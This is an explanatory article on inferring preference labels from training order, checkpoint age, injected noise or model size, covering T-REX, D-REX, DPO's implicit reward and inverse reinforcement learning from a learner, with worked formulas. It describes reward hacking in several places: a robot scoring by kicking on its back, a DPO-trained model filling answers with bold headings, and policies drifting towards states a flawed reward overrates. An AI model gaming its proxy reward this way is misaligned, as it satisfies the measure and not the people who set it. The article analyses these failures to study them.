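# When training order can stand in for human preference labels

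## What it means to infer preferences from training order

In reward learning, a machine learning system's goal comes from examples or comparisons of behaviour instead of a hand-written formula. In the most familiar version, people say which of two pieces of behaviour is better. Engineers fit a scoring function to many thousands of these judgements, then use it as the goal of further training. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the technique that became famous with ChatGPT, works this way.

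Inferring preferences from training order means using where two recordings came from to decide which shows the better behaviour, so nobody has to watch either of them. This relies on the assumption that an agent late in its training probably does its job better than the same agent early on, and that an intact agent probably does it better than a deliberately degraded copy. The danger is that agents sometimes get worse in ways that only a person watching would notice.

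### A robot that learns to run

HalfCheetah is a standard test problem in which a simulated two-legged robot has to move forward as fast as possible without falling. The robot's policy, the rule that picks its actions, is a neural network that takes in its current state (joint angles and speeds) and outputs probabilities for how hard to drive each motor. A rollout, or trajectory, is a recording of the states and actions as the policy runs, here for 1,000 time steps. At each step the simulator gives a number called the reward, which here is mostly forward speed. A rollout's return is the sum of its rewards.

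Training nudges the policy towards actions that led to higher returns. Engineers save copies of the policy during training, called checkpoints. In *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) trained a HalfCheetah agent for 500 training steps, saved a checkpoint every five steps, and recorded one rollout from each. This gave them about a hundred recordings of the same robot at different stages of competence. The person or agent that produces such recordings is called the demonstrator.

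In a simulator, the designer knows the true reward, which is the measure of success they actually care about. Nobody can write down the true reward for a household robot or a chatbot, so the designer trains on a measurable proxy. If the proxy for running were leg speed, a robot could score highly by lying on its back and kicking, without moving forward. Reward hacking means getting a high proxy score through behaviour the designer does not want. A reward model, or learned reward, is a proxy learned from data, and an agent can hack it in the same way.

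Why learn a reward at all, when an agent could simply copy the recordings? Because copying tends to stop at the demonstrator's level, while a reward can in principle point past it. Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, give the exact definition. Write $J(\pi \mid R^*)$ for the expected return of a policy $\pi$ under the true reward $R^*$, and $J(\mathcal{D} \mid R^*)$ for the average return of the demonstrations $\mathcal{D}$. A new policy $\hat\pi$ extrapolates beyond the demonstrator if

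$$J(\hat\pi \mid R^*) > J(\mathcal{D} \mid R^*).$$

A policy extrapolates when it outperforms the best demonstration in $\mathcal{D}$, which is much harder when the recordings range from flailing to competent. People also say that the learned reward extrapolates when it correctly ranks rollouts that are better than any in its training data.

### Fitting a reward to comparisons

Suppose now that somebody has supplied preference labels, each of which marks one of two rollouts as the better. T-REX (Trajectory-ranked Reward Extrapolation), the method that Brown and colleagues introduced with the HalfCheetah recordings, fits a network $\hat r_\theta(s)$ that gives a reward to every single state. Summing those over a rollout $\tau$ gives its predicted return $\hat J(\tau)$. To compare predictions with labels one needs a probability, and the usual source is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical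 model of paired comparisons from 1952:

$$P(\tau_j \succ \tau_i) = \frac{e^{\hat J(\tau_j)}}{e^{\hat J(\tau_i)} + e^{\hat J(\tau_j)}} = \sigma\big(\hat J(\tau_j) - \hat J(\tau_i)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The symbol $\succ$ means "is better than". If the label puts $\tau_j$ on top, the cross-entropy loss for the pair is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log P(\tau_j \succ \tau_i),$$

and training adjusts $\theta$ to make the total over all pairs as small as possible.

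If the network predicts a return of 2 for a late rollout and 1 for an early one, the probability that the late one is better is $e^2/(e^2 + e^1) \approx 7.39/(7.39 + 2.72) \approx 0.73$. If the late one is labeled better, the loss is $-\log 0.73 \approx 0.31$. With the opposite label, the probability is 0.27 and the loss is about 1.31. The gradient of the loss with respect to the gap between the two predictions has magnitude one minus the probability of the label, so a label that contradicts the current predictions changes them more (0.73 here) than one that agrees with them (0.27).

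The formula uses only the difference between the two returns, so predictions of 102 and 101 would give the same 0.73. Lambert (2026) makes this point about reward models in general in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. A reward fitted to comparisons therefore contains no information about whether either rollout was good.

Random label errors do less harm than systematic ones. If the labels on some kind of pair are right four times out of five, the loss is lowest where the predicted probability is 0.8, which means a gap of $\log 4 \approx 1.39$. The errors shrink the gap but don't change its direction. T-REX deliberately adds this kind of noise by training on short random snippets (50 steps for the robots) and giving each one the label of its whole rollout, even when the snippet from the worse rollout is the better of the two. But if every rollout with a certain fault gets the higher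 label, the model will learn to reward the fault, and the loss will still be very low.

With language models, the prompt plays the part of the starting state and the answer is the rollout. Many experiments skip the separate reward network and use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on the pairs themselves. There is still a reward in there. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, goes through the derivation: up to a constant that cancels within each pair, the implicit reward of answer $y$ to prompt $x$ is

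$$\hat r(x,y) = \beta\,\big(\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big),$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen reference copy, normally of the model at the start, and $\beta$ is a scaling constant. Put the difference of two such rewards into the sigmoid above and the result is the DPO loss.

Nothing in any of these formulas depends on who supplied the label.

### What a human label costs

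Estimates of the cost of human preference labels vary widely. Lambert puts a single human preference at $1 or more as of 2026, sometimes above $10 per prompt, and considers a contract of about $500,000, with weekly deliveries over six weeks, small. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which documents a large effort to collect preference pairs, reports only $0.10 to $0.70 per pair. Time was the main constraint on that project. Fewer than 20 trained annotators spent ten seconds to five minutes on each pair and produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months. The preference data for Tülu 3, an openly published recipe for training language models, starts from 271,000 prompts. At the Skywork pace, labeling each one once would take about two years.

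AI labels are far cheaper than human ones. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) estimated $0.06 for an AI label and $0.67 for a human one, and Lambert now puts an AI label below one cent. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost of annotating the Tülu 3 data with OpenAI's GPT-4o at about $10,000. So price alone is no longer a strong reason to use training order, at least where a competent AI judge exists.

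The better case concerns behaviour that is hard to judge. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (2025) observes that people struggle to evaluate what a system does once it outperforms them at a task. An AI judge may not have the same difficulties, but it has its own biases; Lambert describes AI preference data as low in noise and high in bias. People are unreliable even on easy material. Brown and colleagues paid crowdworkers to compare videos of Atari games, took the most common of six votes for each pair, and threw out ties. The resulting labels still matched the true scores on only 63% to 88% of pairs.

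### Orderings that need no judge

Engineers already produce some preference labels automatically by checking the content of responses. In mathematics, they rank a correct answer above an incorrect one. If a prompt asks for a poem in which every sentence starts with the letter g, they rank a poem that does this above one that doesn't. Preferences inferred from training order, by contrast, rely only on a record of which policy produced each response.

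Time-based ordering ranks rollouts by the age of the checkpoint, later above earlier. Brown and colleagues tried this as a variation on T-REX (their main experiments ranked rollouts by true return), and the learned rewards were still useful. For the labels to be right, true return has to rise over training, at least across most pairs. Neighbouring checkpoints will often be out of order because learning is uneven, but these errors are random and harmless. The signal that drove the training matters more. The HalfCheetah agent trained on the true reward, so its later rollouts could be expected to be better. Had it trained on leg speed, the later rollouts would show more kicking, and the time-based labels would rank them highest. Time-based ordering therefore assumes that the reward the agent was learning to maximise agrees with what the designer wants.

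Noise-based ordering creates bad examples by making a policy that imitates the demonstrator act randomly some of the time. It then ranks the policy's rollouts by how much noise was added, with the least noisy ranked best. Brown and colleagues built their D-REX method on this ranking. The method assumes that the demonstrations are better than a purely random policy, and that performance worsens as noise increases until it is no better than random. They call this assumption weak, which seems right for a running robot, since a gait takes coordination and random motor commands ruin it. The assumption seems less safe when the policy typically fails by getting stuck, because some random movement may help a robot wedged against a wall.

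Strength-based ordering is the language-model version. Geng and colleagues marked the answer from the larger of two models in the same family as better, for instance the 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 over the 1.5-billion one. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) applied the same rule to reasoning problems, with a 7-billion model over a 3-billion one, and training on those pairs improved the reasoning models too. Both studies rely on the larger model giving better answers on average, on the prompts in use and in the respect that matters. A larger model may be much better at arithmetic but no better at admitting ignorance. Zhao notes that the rejected answer may also come from an earlier checkpoint of the same model, in which case strength-based and time-based ordering are the same.

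### Right order, right reason, right behaviour

Whether preference labels inferred from training order work involves three separate questions: whether the order is correct, whether the fitted reward captures the reason for the order, and whether optimising that reward beyond the data still gives good behaviour. A method can do well on one and fail on another.

Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs whose assumed order matches their order under the true reward. When the true reward is unavailable, researchers use a substitute. Geng and colleagues found that labels based on model size matched GPT-4o's judgments on 80.5% of pairs, though GPT-4o is also fallible. In *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also label pairs by model size, which they call a noisy proxy for quality, but they checked their labels against known correct answers. This check is more reliable,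 but it cannot rank two answers that are both right or both wrong.

Even when the order is correct, a reward can learn the wrong feature. Later HalfCheetah rollouts are faster, but they may also be more upright or bouncier, and a reward based on bounce will then sort the pairs as well as one based on distance. Rollouts with injected noise are jerky, so a penalty on jerkiness could rank them while ignoring where the robot went. Testing on held-out pairs does not expose this problem if those pairs come from the same checkpoints or noise levels, because they contain the same correlations. In Zhao's language example, annotators favour detailed answers because the terse ones leave out important qualifications, and the reward model learns to favour length. The source of the rejected answers also limits what a reward can learn. If they are all obviously bad, the pairs teach only coarse distinctions.

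Optimisation then leads the policy to write answers that the comparisons did not cover. Zhao uses the term "reward-model generalisation gap" for the difference between how well the reward model predicts preferences on the answers in its training data and how well it predicts them on the optimised policy's answers. Accuracy on the original pairs alone is not enough to measure this gap.

An experiment by Geng and colleagues shows that training on a small difference between answers can greatly change a policy. A language model's answers averaged 5.9 bold section headings before they trained it with DPO on pairs in which the better answer had three headings and the worse had two. Afterwards its answers averaged 81.1, with nearly every word a new heading. Training with the labels reversed lowered the average to 1.1, and pairs with three headings on both sides left it at 6.1, so the change depended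 on which answer was labeled better. Every label was correct, since the experimenters had defined quality as the number of headings. By that definition, the model extrapolated far beyond its training examples, none of which had more than three headings. By the standard of anyone who has to read the answers, the same pairs led to reward hacking.

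## Theory: when a ranking is enough to beat the demonstrator

The model that learned to write 81 headings had correct labels and an effective optimiser but still produced answers nobody would want, so correct labels do not guarantee a better policy. In the D-REX paper, Brown and colleagues derived a condition that does, and argued that rankings help to meet it. The condition holds up well, but the argument about rankings relies on assumptions that noise schedules and training runs rarely satisfy.

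### The condition

Each state $s$ has a list of features $\phi(s)$, which are numbers such as the robot's forward speed and body tilt. The learned reward is a weighted sum of these features, $\hat R(s) = w^T\phi(s)$, where $w$ is the list of weights. The features may come from inside a neural network, so using a weighted sum is less restrictive than it looks.

The return now includes a discount factor $\gamma$, slightly below 1, which multiplies a reward $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$. A policy's feature counts $\Phi_\pi$ are the discounted sum of features along a rollout, averaged over the policy's rollouts. The policy's expected return under the learned reward is then $w^T\Phi_\pi$.

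Write the true reward as $R^*(s) = \hat R(s) + \epsilon(s)$, so that $\epsilon(s)$ is the learned reward's error in state $s$, and scale the weights so that their absolute values sum to at most 1. By Theorem 1, the learned policy $\hat\pi$ is certain to beat the demonstrations' average return if

$$J(\pi^* \mid R^*) - J(\mathcal{D} \mid R^*) > \epsilon_\Phi + \frac{2\lVert\epsilon\rVert_\infty}{1-\gamma}.$$

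The left side is the demonstrator's shortfall, the true return it loses compared with the optimal policy $\pi^*$. On the right, $\epsilon_\Phi = \lVert\Phi_{\pi^*} - \Phi_{\hat\pi}\rVert_\infty$ is the feature gap, the largest difference between the optimal and learned policies' counts for any single feature. The term $\lVert\epsilon\rVert_\infty$ is the largest absolute error in any state.

The proof puts a ceiling on the learned policy's own shortfall, which has two parts. One is $w^T(\Phi_{\pi^*} - \Phi_{\hat\pi})$, which cannot exceed $\epsilon_\Phi$ because the weights are small. The other comes from the errors. At worst, the learned reward underrates every state on the optimal policy's path by $\lVert\epsilon\rVert_\infty$ and overrates every state on the learned policy's path by the same amount. That costs $2\lVert\epsilon\rVert_\infty$ per step, and $1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots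 = 1/(1-\gamma)$. If the demonstrator falls short by more than this ceiling, the learned policy must be better. (The last line of the printed proof has a minus sign before the error term. The plus sign in the theorem is right.)

If the reward error is 0.01 and the feature gap is 0.5, the demonstrator must fall short by more than $0.5 + 0.02/0.1 = 0.7$ when $\gamma = 0.9$, and by more than $0.5 + 0.02/0.01 = 2.5$ when $\gamma = 0.99$. But returns also grow with $\gamma$. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the highest possible return is 10 in the first case and 100 in the second, so the error term is 2% of the range in both.

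If reinforcement learning finds the best policy for $\hat R$, then $w^T\Phi_{\hat\pi}$ is at least as large as $w^T\Phi_{\pi^*}$. The first part of the shortfall therefore cannot be positive, so the feature gap no longer matters and the thresholds fall to 0.2 and 2.

The theorem's guarantee is easier to obtain when the demonstrator is poor, because there is more room for error. It doesn't guarantee that a learned policy will beat a nearly optimal demonstrator, though the policy may still do so, because real errors seldom combine in the worst possible way.

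### Why a ranking cannot confirm it

Checking the condition requires knowing the optimal policy's true return, and someone who knew that would have little need for a learned reward. Even if one assumes that the demonstrator is poor, the error term on the right-hand side is hard to check because it is a maximum over all states, including states that appear in no recording.

Suppose a learned HalfCheetah reward is accurate to within 0.01 in every recorded state but wrong by 1 when the robot is on its back, a posture that no recording contains. With a largest error of 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, the theorem requires a shortfall of more than 200. The highest possible return is about 100, so the guarantee no longer applies, even though accuracy on held-out recordings is unchanged. If the error is an overestimate, the policy may well end up in that posture, because training pushes it towards states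 with high learned reward.

In *STARC*, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) raise the same objection to test-set accuracy in general, and show that the numerical size of an error is a poor guide to its effects. Multiplying a reward by 1,000 changes its values greatly but keeps every policy's rank the same. If a reward is close to zero everywhere, flipping its sign reverses the ranking even though the values barely change. A ranking does not fix the scale of the reward, so even a perfect ranking does not determine $\lVert\epsilon\rVert_\infty$.

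Their alternative is a family of distances between rewards that ignore differences that don't affect how policies rank. They prove that a small distance is both necessary and sufficient for low worst-case regret, which is the largest loss of true return that could result from trusting the learned reward. These distances are a much better measure, but computing them still requires the true reward, and they are hard to estimate from samples. In a simulated reaching task, the estimated distance was 0.90 between two rewards that rank all policies identically, when it should have been 0, and 1.71 between a reward and its exact negative.

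### What a ranking adds to a demonstration

The argument for rankings is that they reduce the reward error. It starts from an example in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Ranked Experts* (Castro, Li and Zhang, 2019). Inverse reinforcement learning means working out a reward from behaviour. In the example, an agent makes one decision. Action $a$ leads to state 1, $b$ to state 2 and $c$ to state 3. Say the true rewards for these states are 1, −100 and 0.

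An optimal demonstrator picks $a$. A reward of 1 for state 1 and 0 for the other two fully explains that choice but treats $b$ and $c$ as equal. Proposition 1 of the D-REX paper shows that such cases exist, and that adding the ranking $a \succ c \succ b$ forces the learned reward to put state 3 above state 2. The difference doesn't matter while $a$ is available, but if $a$ stops working, an agent whose reward was learned without the ranking has no reason to prefer $c$, which returns 0, to $b$, which returns −100.

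Castro and colleagues also tested their method on a 16 by 16 grid in which even rows gave more reward than odd ones, a difference that could not be inferred from the optimal policy. Using policies of four ranks, the method learned to prefer the even rows, and its policies performed at least 20% better than those of a standard method trained only on the expert. This result is more an illustration than a benchmark. Castro posted the paper almost unchanged eight years after a conference had rejected it, partly so that Brown could cite the proposition.

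Proposition 2 turns the idea into geometry. Under weights $w$, policy $\pi_1$ is at least as good as $\pi_2$ exactly when

$$w^T(\Phi_{\pi_1} - \Phi_{\pi_2}) \ge 0.$$

Each comparison therefore cuts the space of weight vectors with a plane through the origin and discards one side. Brown and colleagues define reward ambiguity as the volume that remains, counting only vectors of length at most 1. An optimal demonstration supplies the comparisons between $\pi^*$ and every other policy. A total ranking also supplies the comparisons among those other policies, so it leaves the same volume or less.

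This proof is limited in practice because it requires a total ranking of every possible policy, including the optimal one, and nobody has such a ranking. A ranking of twenty mediocre rollouts could easily leave more ambiguity about the reward than one optimal demonstration. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024) shows that sub-optimal experts can greatly shrink the set of compatible rewards, but this related result has a similar limit because it also assumes an optimal expert.

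A partial ranking can lead to the wrong reward even when every comparison in it is correct. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) give an example with three actions, of which only action 1 earns any true reward. One demonstrator always picks action 1. Two others pick action 2 nearly always and action 1 perhaps 1% of the time. A fourth always picks action 3. The data are three correct comparisons, each ranking one of the first three demonstrators above the fourth. When Kim and colleagues fit a reward with the T-REX loss, requiring the rewards to be non-negative and sum to 1, all of the reward goes to action 2, so a policy trained on it earns no true reward.

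This happens because two of the three comparisons are mainly between action 2 and action 3, and none is between the perfect demonstrator and the two nearly useless ones. Adding that comparison puts action 1 back on top. A noise schedule ranks every level against every other, so it would normally include this comparison. The case therefore mostly shows the risk of missing comparisons.

### Seven comparisons, if they are random

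How many comparisons does it take? Corollary 1 of the D-REX paper has a startlingly small answer. To remove $x$% of the ambiguity it suffices to have

$$k = \log_2\frac{1}{1 - x/100}$$

random half-space constraints, meaning correct comparisons drawn at random from all possible pairs of rollouts. For 99% this is $\log_2 100 \approx 6.6$, so seven comparisons will do, and ten remove 99.9%. The reasoning is that a plane through the origin discards half of all weight vectors, so $k$ planes leave $1/2^k$ of them.

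The first plane discards half. For later planes, Brown and colleagues assume that the wrong weight vectors are spread evenly over the constraints that could eliminate them, but few comparisons can separate the true vector from those close to it. With two features and comparison planes in uniformly random directions, a vector at angle $\theta$ from the truth survives a comparison with probability $1 - \theta/\pi$. Averaging over all angles leaves $1/(k+1)$ of the vectors after $k$ comparisons, so seven comparisons leave an eighth, and getting down to 1% takes 99. The corollary is much more accurate with a hundred features, because nearly all wrong vectors are then almost perpendicular to the true one and each early comparison removes about half. Even so, removing 99% of the volume does not guarantee a small $\lVert\epsilon\rVert_\infty$, and the remaining 1% can include a reward that leads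 to bad behaviour.

The bigger problem is the assumption that the constraints are random. Brown and colleagues concede that sampling random constraints is infeasible in practice, and they offer noise injection as a way to get variety. But the pairs from one noise schedule all compare versions of the same policy with different amounts of noise. Suppose the intact policy covers a distance of 10 with a jerkiness of 0, the half-random one covers 5 with a jerkiness of 5, and the fully random one covers 0 with a jerkiness of 10. The differences in feature counts are (5, −5), (5, −5) and (10, −10). These all point in the same direction, so the three comparisons impose only one constraint, which half of all weight vectors satisfy. One of those vectors penalises jerkiness heavily and distance slightly. It ranks all three policies correctly, but the best policy under it is to stand still.

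D-REX used twenty noise levels with five rollouts each in its robot experiments, which allows 4,750 pairs of rollouts from different levels. Real rollouts vary, so those pairs provide more than one distinct constraint on the reward, but far fewer than 4,750 independent ones. Pairs of checkpoints from a single training run are similarly redundant when speed and bounce increase together.

New data help when they rule out a reward that the earlier data allowed. Kim and colleagues prove this in a setting where each demonstrator comes with a declared limit on its shortfall. A new demonstrator narrows the set of possible rewards exactly when its shortfall would exceed its limit under some reward still in the set. One way this can happen is that the new demonstrator visits new situations. If the earlier data cover 50 combinations of state and action, and the new demonstrator spends 20% of its time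 outside them, any declared limit below $0.2/50 = 0.004$ is enough to narrow the set, on a scale where all rewards sum to 1. This result favours adding noise, since noise takes a policy to new situations, but more rollouts at the same noise levels add less.

### Whether more noise means a lower return

All of this presupposes that the comparisons are correct. For noise-based ordering, Brown and colleagues give an argument in an appendix, and it works by counting mistakes. Let $\beta$ be the probability that the policy imitating the demonstrator picks the optimal action, $|A|$ the number of actions, and $\epsilon$ (now a noise level, no longer a reward error) the probability that a uniformly random action replaces the policy's choice. A suboptimal action then occurs with probability

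$$p_\epsilon = (1-\beta)(1-\epsilon) + \epsilon\,\frac{|A|-1}{|A|},$$

which for a large number of actions is close to $1 - \beta(1-\epsilon)$. Over $T$ steps the expected number of mistakes is $T$ times this. A policy that is right 80% of the time makes about 200 mistakes in 1,000 steps with no noise, 600 at half noise and 1,000 when every action is random. By the exact formula, mistakes increase with noise whenever $\beta > 1/|A|$, that is, whenever the policy picks the right action more often than chance would.

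For long rollouts the count also stays close to its average. At half noise its standard deviation is about 15. Two rollouts whose noise levels differ by 0.1 have expected counts that differ by 80, so the count will almost never put them in the wrong order.

This argument requires exactly one optimal action in each state, the same $\beta$ everywhere, and states that are independent of one another. Independence fails for a running robot, because a stumble at one step affects what happens at the next. The argument also concerns the number of mistakes, which determines return only if all mistakes lower it by about the same amount, and one fall can lower return more than a hundred slightly weak strides.

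To deal with knock-on effects, Brown and colleagues turn to a bound from Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, who showed that the loss from imitation errors can grow with the square of the task's length. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) explains the square informally: a learner that cannot get back on track after its first mistake loses every step that remains. The D-REX version is

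$$J(\pi_{\text{BC}}(\cdot \mid \epsilon)) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\big(1 - \beta(1-\epsilon)\big),$$

where $\pi_{\text{BC}}$ is the imitating policy and $J$ has to mean cost, so that higher is worse, the reverse of its meaning in the rest of the paper.

The right-hand side is only an upper limit, so the cost can stay flat or fall even as the limit rises with noise. In the running example, the limit is also far too loose to be informative. It allows an extra cost of 200,000 with no noise and 600,000 at half noise, but a rollout of 1,000 steps costing at most 1 each cannot cost more than 1,000.

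Brown and colleagues prove that mistakes become more frequent as noise rises. They present this as proof that expected return falls, which assumes that more mistakes mean lower return. That assumption is reasonable for many tasks, but they found an exception in Breakout, where a noise-free imitator may fail to release a new ball, so a little randomness helps. The argument also applies only to noise. It doesn't address whether later checkpoints are better, so learning from an agent's successive policies needs a separate theory.

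### Right on average and right for each pair

A preference label compares two particular rollouts, so it can be wrong even if expected return falls steadily with noise. Suppose returns at each noise level follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20. If the averages of two levels are 10 apart, the rollout with less noise has the higher return only 64% of the time. If they are 40 apart, it does 92% of the time. It therefore makes sense to avoid close pairs. In the robot experiments, Brown and colleagues discarded pairs whose noise levels differed by less than 0.3, and found that this made reward learning more stable. Comparing the averages of five rollouts from each level also helps, raising the 64% to 79%. The wrong labels that remain do little harm if they are random, since they only shrink the fitted gap.

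A correct ranking of every pair of rollouts can be less useful than a ranking of average returns. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out what unlimited comparisons of various kinds can determine. A perfect ranking of individual rollouts doesn't show how much better one is than another, so it is not enough to find the optimal policy when outcomes are partly random.

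In the earlier example, an agent chose between $a$, $b$ and $c$. If we replace $a$ with an action $d$ that leads to state 1 or state 2 with equal probability, the true expected reward of $d$ is $(1 - 100)/2 = -49.5$, far worse than the certain 0 from $c$. A learned reward of 1 for state 1, 0.1 for state 3 and 0 for state 2 ranks every outcome correctly, but it gives $d$ an expected reward of 0.5 and $c$ only 0.1, so an agent trained on it will choose $d$. Knowing that $c$ has a higher average reward than $d$ is enough to rule out this learned reward. Skalse and colleagues prove that a complete ranking of average rewards, covering every possible mixture of rollouts, determines the reward up to its scale and some differences that do not affect how policies rank in that environment.

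They also show that a labeller's mistakes can be informative. If people confuse two rollouts more often when the returns are close, at exactly the rates in the Bradley-Terry model, then we can infer the size of the gap in return from the error rates. Labels based on noise levels don't contain this information, because the less noisy rollout always gets the higher rank, whatever the gap.

What the size of the fitted gap does measure is easiest to see with two noise levels. If the reward model is flexible enough, the loss is lowest when the predicted return of a rollout $\tau$ is, up to a constant,

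$$\hat J(\tau) = \log\frac{p_{\text{low}}(\tau)}{p_{\text{high}}(\tau)},$$

where $p_{\text{low}}$ and $p_{\text{high}}$ are the probabilities of that rollout at the lower and the higher noise level. The model is estimating how recognisable the noise is. A twitch that costs the robot nothing gets a large penalty if only the noisier policy twitches, and a disaster that is equally common at both levels gets none.

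## Theory: what watching an agent learn reveals about its reward

A time-based label records only which of two checkpoints came later. But between those checkpoints, training on a reward made some actions more likely and others less likely. Someone who understands how the agent learns can try to infer the reward from those changes.

In 1998, the computer scientist Stuart Russell asked whether one can determine a reward function "by observation during, rather than after, learning" (quoted in Guo, Agrawal and colleagues, 2021, *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator*). *Learning from a Learner* (Jacq, Geist and colleagues, 2019) turned this into a problem with two agents. A learner practises a task and improves. An observer sees the learner's states and actions but not its rewards, and tries to infer the reward from how the learner's policy changes. If that works, the observer can train on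 the recovered reward for longer than the learner did and outperform it.

### Working backwards from one improvement

The observer needs a model of how the learner updates its policy. Jacq and colleagues use soft policy improvement, which is the basis of several modern algorithms. The learner gets a bonus for keeping its choices varied, and the constant $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the current policy $\pi_1$ from then on. The next policy is

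$$\pi_2(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)/\alpha}}{Z(s)},$$

where $Z(s)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Taking logarithms gives

$$\alpha \log \pi_2(a \mid s) = Q(s,a) - \alpha \log Z(s).$$

Since $Z(s)$ is the same for every action, differences in log-probability within a state equal differences in value, apart from the factor $\alpha$. With two actions and $\alpha = 1$, a value gap of 1 gives the same 73% to 27% split as in the Bradley-Terry example.

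A value includes everything that happens afterwards, so one more step is necessary to get the reward. The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows:

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s',\,a' \sim \pi_1}\big[Q(s',a') - \alpha \log \pi_1(a' \mid s')\big].$$

Putting $\alpha \log \pi_2$ in place of $Q$ and solving for the reward gives

$$\bar r(s,a) = \alpha \log \pi_2(a \mid s) + \alpha\gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s',\,a' \sim \pi_1}\left[\log \frac{\pi_1(a' \mid s')}{\pi_2(a' \mid s')}\right].$$

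In the current state, only the new log-probability matters. The change in log-probabilities enters through the next state, where its average is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. The implicit reward in DPO instead contains the change in the current state, because DPO penalises movement away from a reference model, while soft improvement rewards variety regardless of the old policy.

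The recovered reward $\bar r$ has a bar because the substitution ignored $Z(s)$. It differs from the true reward by $f(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[f(s')]$, where $f(s) = -\alpha \log Z(s)$. Along a rollout, each state's $f$ is subtracted on arrival and added on departure, so only the starting state's $f$ remains, which no policy can affect. Both rewards therefore have the same optimal policy. This ambiguity, called shaping, is harmless only while the environment stays the same, because the cancellation depends on which states follow which. If the robot got heavier legs, the recovered reward might have a different optimal policy from the true one.

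Jacq and colleagues checked the formula on a small grid. The learner started with a uniformly random policy, which scored −19.7, and one soft improvement raised its score to 0.72. The observer saw only these two policies, but it knew both exactly, along with the environment, $\gamma$ and $\alpha$. It recovered a reward whose optimal policy scored 5.68, the best possible.

Real learners seldom make a full soft improvement. Suppose two actions in a one-step task have rewards that differ by 1, $\alpha$ is 1, and a cautious learner goes from choosing the better action 50% of the time to 60%. The formula then gives a reward difference of $\log(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$, which ranks the actions correctly but underestimates the difference.

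In practice, the method must estimate the policies from recorded actions, then look for a single reward that explains all the updates, with a separate shaping term for each. On the same grid, Jacq and colleagues gave the observer 1,000 state-action pairs per update and a deliberately wrong $\alpha$ of 0.7 instead of 0.3. After watching a soft-improvement learner that scored 4.18, the observer scored 4.68. When the learner used Q-learning, an older algorithm that estimates action values directly, the observer scored 3.65, slightly below the learner's 3.99.

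Jacq and colleagues also tested simulated robots that learned with PPO, a widely used algorithm that keeps each update small. On a scale where 0 is the learner's first observed policy and 1 its last, the observer scored 1.54 on Reacher (an arm that reaches for a target), 1.53 on the four-legged Ant and 1.40 on HalfCheetah. They had stopped the learners early, so these scores show that the observer could continue an unfinished improvement, which is easier than beating a fully trained agent. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, the observer scored −0.99, worse than where the learner began. They suspect that the robot fell so often early on that the observer inferred that lying on the ground was rewarding.

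### Treating each update as a gradient step

Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli (2020), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner*, make a different assumption. A policy network has a list of adjustable parameters $\theta$, and they suppose that each update moves $\theta$ in the direction that raises the expected return fastest. The reward is again a weighted sum of features with weights $w$. Let $D_t$ be a table with a row for each parameter and a column for each feature, whose entries show how fast a feature count rises as a parameter rises. If $\eta_t$ is the learning rate, the size of the step, then

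$$\theta_{t+1} - \theta_t = \eta_t D_t w.$$

Everything here except $w$ comes from the record or from estimates based on it. Several updates usually give more equations than there are weights, and with noise no $w$ satisfies them all, so the observer minimises the sum of squared mismatches. Writing $\Delta_t$ for the parameter change, the solution is

$$\hat w = \Big(\sum_t \eta_t^2 D_t^T D_t\Big)^{-1} \sum_t \eta_t D_t^T \Delta_t.$$

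Take a running robot with two features, distance and bounce, and a policy with two parameters. Raising the first parameter by one unit adds 2 to distance and 1 to bounce. Raising the second adds 1 to distance and 3 to bounce. The learning rate is 0.1, and the observer sees the parameters change by 0.2 and 0.1. Dividing by the learning rate leaves two equations:

$$2w_1 + w_2 = 2, \qquad w_1 + 3w_2 = 1.$$

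The solution is $w_1 = 1$ and $w_2 = 0$, so the learner was training on distance alone.

A time-based label for the same update would fit either reward, because the later policy has more of both distance and bounce. Distance rose by about $2 \times 0.2 + 1 \times 0.1 = 0.5$, and bounce by about $1 \times 0.2 + 3 \times 0.1 = 0.5$. The gradient method can separate the two rewards because it uses the direction of the parameter change, and a learner rewarded for bounce would have moved the second parameter more.

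Measurement errors matter more when features move together. If the observer overestimates the first parameter's change and gets 2.1 on the right of the first equation, the weights come out as 1.06 and −0.02. Adding an accurate observation of the same update brings the least-squares answer to 1.03 and −0.01. But if the second parameter had nearly the same effects as the first, adding 2 to distance and 1.1 to bounce, an error of the same size would give weights of 1.55 and −1, a large penalty on bounce that the learner never had. The error bound that Ramponi and colleagues prove likewise grows as the features become harder to tell apart. Part of the bound shrinks only with more rollouts per policy, not with more observed updates, though that part made no visible difference in their grid experiments.

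Unlike a ranking, the method doesn't need the learner to improve at every step. A gradient step that is too long can lower the return, which would make a time-based label wrong, but the direction of the step still gives the right information. If the learning rates are unknown, the method can estimate them along with the weights, but it can't recover the overall scale of the weights, because doubling all the weights and halving all the rates gives the same updates.

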